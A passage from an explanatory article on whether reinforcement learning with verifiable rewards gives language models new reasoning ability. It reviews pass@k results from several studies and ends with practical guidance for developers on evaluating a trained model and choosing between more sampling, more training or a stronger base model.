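Cai and colleagues used a curriculum to get past groups in which every attempt fails. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger "teacher" model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times.

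The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and after the curriculum the model solved the problem in 226 of them. In another 38 cases, the starting model had solved the problem at least once, but the trained model failed all 256 attempts.

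The gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher also supplied new solutions and no model in the comparison received only those solutions. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Given 256 attempts at each problem, Qwen3-8B solved 12.2 per cent of the 2025 AIME. Random guessing would solve about twice as many if every attempt gave a valid answer, so many of the model's attempts probably ended without one. With a single attempt at each 2024 problem, it scored zero, while Zhang and colleagues measured 20 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base, the pre-trained version of the same model.

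Training that only taught the models to finish and give an answer in the right format would therefore raise pass@256 and allow more lucky guesses. Cai and colleagues graded the answers without checking the reasoning. Their two sets of pass@1 figures also disagree. For example, they report both 63.9 and 46.1 per cent for the same model on the same test, and the higher figure matches the model's score with two attempts.

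#### Agents that search

*KARL* (2026) describes agents that search a collection of documents many times before answering. The AI research group at the data company Databricks trained them with a reinforcement learning method other than GRPO. One agent, based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air, learned to write biomedical reports from many sources. A grader checked each report against a list of facts it should contain.

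After three rounds of training, the best of two reports by the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the base model. The researchers describe this as solving problems in two attempts that the base model cannot solve in 16, but they measured the best score among k attempts, not the number of problems solved. The agent may therefore have written more complete reports on every question without answering any that the base model could not. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a report needs several correct facts and random variation gives more help to the model with 16 attempts. The main limits are that the test had only 65 questions and that k stopped at 16, since the base model in the AIME test was also still far behind at that point.

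A second agent learned to find a single person, place or thing that fits several clues. Before training, the researchers removed every question that the base model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, the agent correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions that the base model had always failed at least once in 16 attempts. It had not trained on those questions, so it must have learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

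Some questions would have left that group even without training, though. A model with a 4 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about half the time. It then has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. The researchers could have measured this effect by sampling the base model a second time.

When its text gets too long, this agent summarises its findings so far and continues from the summary. In a further experiment that helps explain what the agent learned, the researchers had one model search and another write the summaries.

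| Model that searches | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from better summaries. Summarizing well hardly matters on a short mathematics problem, which may be one reason why results for agents look different.

#### A task that rules out guessing

Luck is least likely to explain the results of Qu's toy experiments, because the checking program verified every intermediate step as well as the answer. The two models that had learned nothing from RLVR on problems combining two string operations improved from it when they first trained on some worked examples of them.

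| Model and number of worked examples | pass@1, before → after RLVR | pass@64, before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

In three of the four cases, RLVR raised pass@64 by 25 to 44 points on problems not used in training, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve in 64 attempts. In the fourth case, pass@64 was already 89 per cent, and RLVR mainly improved pass@1.

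These results suggest that whether RLVR adds new ability depends on what the base model can already do. If the model solves most problems in a set on at least some attempts, it has little left to gain at large k, so RLVR mainly makes it more reliable. If it solves only a few, training on those can help it solve similar problems and raise pass@k even at large k. If it solves none, ordinary RLVR has no correct answers to reinforce. However, the evidence for the second case comes from a toy task, and most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show how much new ability leading models gain from their longer training.

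### A few decisions account for most of the gain

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues traced the improvement on AIME to individual tokens. They ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B on the same text. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, but pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from RLVR. These tokens changed the rest of the solution because the base model continued from them. The average solution length nearly doubled, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, which also gave the model more computation.

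They then tried to find out which tokens mattered.

| Change to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.2% |
| The same, and take the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Take the trained model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Use the trained model throughout | 19.3% |

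The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" did more harm than good, so pausing seems to help only at the right moments. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3 per cent were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

Another experiment tested the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which RLVR just makes the base model's most likely chains more likely. It used a sampling method that approximately raises the probability of each whole chain to the fourth power. This is like lowering the temperature, but for complete chains instead of single tokens. On MATH-500, the method raised pass@1 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for RLVR, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain. RLVR favours correct chains, which are not always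 the most likely ones under the base model. However, the sampling method was imperfect, and on AIME it caused more replies to end in repetition.

At k = 256, the combination of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with about 61.5 per cent for either model alone. The lead over the base model could be due to chance. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but lucky guesses may have contributed to it, because the combination gave more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues say that this result does not prove that RLVR creates new lines of reasoning. It does suggest that the trained model has learned useful choices whose value is partly hidden at large k, because its solutions have become too similar.

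### Testing a trained model

A developer can run the same comparison on a model of their own.

1. **Choose the questions.** Use a few hundred that are typical of the real task and that the model has not trained on. On a 30-problem test, a difference of 3 points is a single problem.
2. **Treat both models equally.** Give the base model worked examples if it needs them, and use the same limit on length. Grade the answers with and without the required format, and count the replies that end without an answer.
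3. **Draw more samples than the largest k.** If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 3 correct out of 256, the estimate for k = 64 is 1 − (192/256) × (191/255) × (190/254), or 58 per cent. Calculate it for each question and then take the average.
4. **Estimate the effect of luck.** Besides reading some of the successful chains, grade each question's samples against the answer to a different question if the answers are numerical. Any matches must be accidental.
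5. **Sample the base model twice.** The number of questions that it solves in only one of the two batches shows how much movement to expect without any training.

Before training, pass@k and Qu's separate tests of each step help to predict what training can do.

| Base model on the task | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Solves most questions in some attempts | RLVR, or more sampling if a program can pick out the right answer |
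| Rarely solves a question but can do each step | Worked solutions, then RLVR |
| Rarely solves a question and fails at some steps | More training on those steps, or a stronger base model |
| Solves questions but fails the tests of single steps | Check the tests, and look for shortcuts or memorised answers |

### More sampling, more training or a stronger base

**More sampling** suits a small number of questions whose answers a program can check. In the AIME tests, four attempts by the base model solved about as many problems as one attempt by the trained model. The four attempts used about 13,000 tokens in total, compared with 6,500 for the trained model's single attempt, but that is still much less compute than a training run. On a very hard problem that justifies hundreds of attempts, the base model may do as well as the trained one, so it makes sense to divide the attempts between them.

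Sampling is much less useful without a program to check the answers. When Zhang and colleagues took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the base model was right on about 17 per cent of the problems. The trained model did better than that with one attempt, and taking its most common answer raised its score to about 26 per cent.

More training is worthwhile when a model will answer many similar questions, or when each user gets only one answer. It works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model answers a question correctly 5 per cent of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will include a correct one and so be useful for training. If most groups contain no correct chain of reasoning, larger groups help a little, but worked solutions usually help more.

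A developer who already has many different solutions to each question may not need reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone, with about 23 solutions per problem, gave a higher pass@32 than RLVR. But fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RLVR left them almost unchanged.

**A stronger base model** is the better choice when a model fails at large k and cannot carry out the separate steps. Qu found that models trained on only one of the two operations gained nothing from RLVR, even after 100 worked examples that used both. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to pre-training, RLVR improved MATH scores much more. Making the model four times as large raised its score before RLVR but did not increase the gain from RLVR.
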